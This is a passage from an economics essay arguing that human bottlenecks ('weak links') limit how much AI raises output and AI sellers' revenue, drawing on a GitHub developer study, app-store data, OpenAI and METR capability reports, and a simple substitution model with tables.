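Programming is the best place to look for weak links because AI has changed one part of the work so much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

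| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With that elasticity, and assuming that writing code is half the cost of a release, the general formula gives only 26 per cent more releases even if code is free.

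These results also show that the additive method depends heavily on where one measures the saving. If developers worked the same hours as before, the time per commit fell by about 64 per cent, far more than the 27 per cent Acemoglu assumed, while the time per release fell by about 23 per cent, slightly less than his figure.

Releases are an imperfect measure of final output, though. With 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, each release contains about twice as many commits as before, and some of the additional commits may be improvements that users value. The study could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for internal use, which may account for much of the benefit.

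Evidence from users is even less encouraging. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time each day for apps, a weak link that coding tools can't remove.

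AI companies charge for the tokens used to write code, so their revenue can grow several times faster than the number of finished programs. This can continue as long as customers think the extra code is worth paying for.

### Broad automation or AI research

In the Epoch AI essay mentioned at the start, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI's value will come mostly from broad automation. They make a historical argument as well as the one about researchers' abilities. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique of the essay, they estimate that R&D has contributed only about 20 per cent of the growth in labour productivity, with the rest coming from sources such as additional equipment. They still expect AI to speed up growth a great deal by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

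Research is a small part of the economy, and even with unlimited research, people would still have to build the factories, run the trials and treat the patients. These tasks would be weak links that limit total output, which strengthens the case that AI's value depends on the share of work it can do.

The formula describes a single moment, so it leaves out the effect of research over time. Suppose AI can do half of all work and the share rises by 5 percentage points a year, reaching 90 per cent in eight years. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, and the share rises twice as fast, it reaches 90 per cent in four. In the simple model with an elasticity of one half, that brings a fivefold rise in output forward by four years. On this view, one narrow use of AI, improving AI itself, makes most of the other uses possible. Erdil and Barnett, who criticise this view, describe the usual version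 as an "intelligence explosion" followed by an industrial one.

OpenAI published some of the best evidence for this view in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is more than thirty times the daily spending of Anthropic's heaviest corporate users of Claude Code, assuming their monthly bill covers about 21 working days.

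METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

Both results concern separate tasks, and AI research has weak links of its own. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46 per cent isn't the share of all research that AI can do. Even if it were, and those tasks became free, output would less than double in the simple model. A computer can check the answers to METR's longest tasks, but it often can't check a decision about what to study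 next. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

In November OpenAI released its record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. It is a more convincing measure because it tracks results rather than tasks. METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This is stronger evidence that progress has accelerated than that AI caused the acceleration, because better ideas from people or greater spending on computers could also have contributed.

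Second Thoughts describes a different objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI improves through use, so each advance must wait until people have put the previous one to work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of practice against itself to become better at chess than any person. Waymo's self-driving cars have needed many years, because engineers had to learn from real streets. Much of the knowledge in a company is also not written down. The objection is weakest for programming and mathematics, which a model can practise in a data centre and which are the skills AI research uses most. It is much stronger for the jobs that a better AI would then have to learn.

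Whichever side is right about growth, most sales would probably come from broad uses. When OpenAI uses its own models for research, no customer pays for that use, just as nobody paid Google for the machine learning that placed its advertisements. An AI company recovers the expense by selling the improved model, and if that model can do most jobs, the buyers will be in most industries. A company that discovered valuable drugs or materials with AI and sold them itself would be an exception.

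### From economic gain to sellers' revenue

The economic gain from AI can be larger or smaller than its sellers' revenue. If a firm pays $100 for some work and AI does it for $90, the firm saves $10 and the seller receives $90. If competition later pushes the price down to $5, the firm saves $95 and the seller receives $5. Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66 per cent would be worth roughly $200 billion a year to an American economy of about $30 trillion. This is less than the $280 billion that the Atlanta Fed expected American firms to spend on AI in 2026, but both figures could be right.

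Weak links widen the gap because payments go to whatever is scarce. The table shows this in the simple model with an elasticity of one half, again assuming that nobody changes jobs. Output starts at 100, and sellers charge what one more unit of a task is worth to buyers.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Amount of those tasks done, compared with before | Total output | Spending on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
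| 10% | 10 times | 110 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 100 times | 111 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10 times | 182 | 17 |
| 50% | 100 times | 198 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 times | 526 | 249 |
| 90% | 100 times | 917 | 76 |

If AI takes over half of all tasks and does ten times as much of them, output rises by 82 per cent, but spending on those tasks falls from 50 to 17. All 17 may be new revenue for AI sellers, since the original 50 went to workers. If AI then does a hundred times the original amount, output rises a little further, but sellers' revenue falls to 2. Something similar happened with computers, which are everywhere but have brought in less than 5 per cent of American GDP since the mid-1980s.

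Automating a larger share of tasks, by contrast, raises spending on them. At ten times the original amount, going from half of all tasks to 90 per cent raises spending about fifteenfold, from 17 to 249. Each automated task is worth more because the economy is larger and fewer human tasks limit it. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall about thirteenfold a year, so sellers would have to keep adding tasks, or much more demanding versions of old ones, to keep their market from shrinking.

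The spending column also shows the most that AI companies could collect. Part of that money would pay for robots, installation and the people who check the work, and AI companies would pass much of the rest on to chip makers and power companies. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the benefit they create, and if that holds for AI, profit would be smaller still. A seller with no close rivals could keep prices higher by supplying less. It would then earn more from a fixed set of tasks, but the economy would gain less from them.
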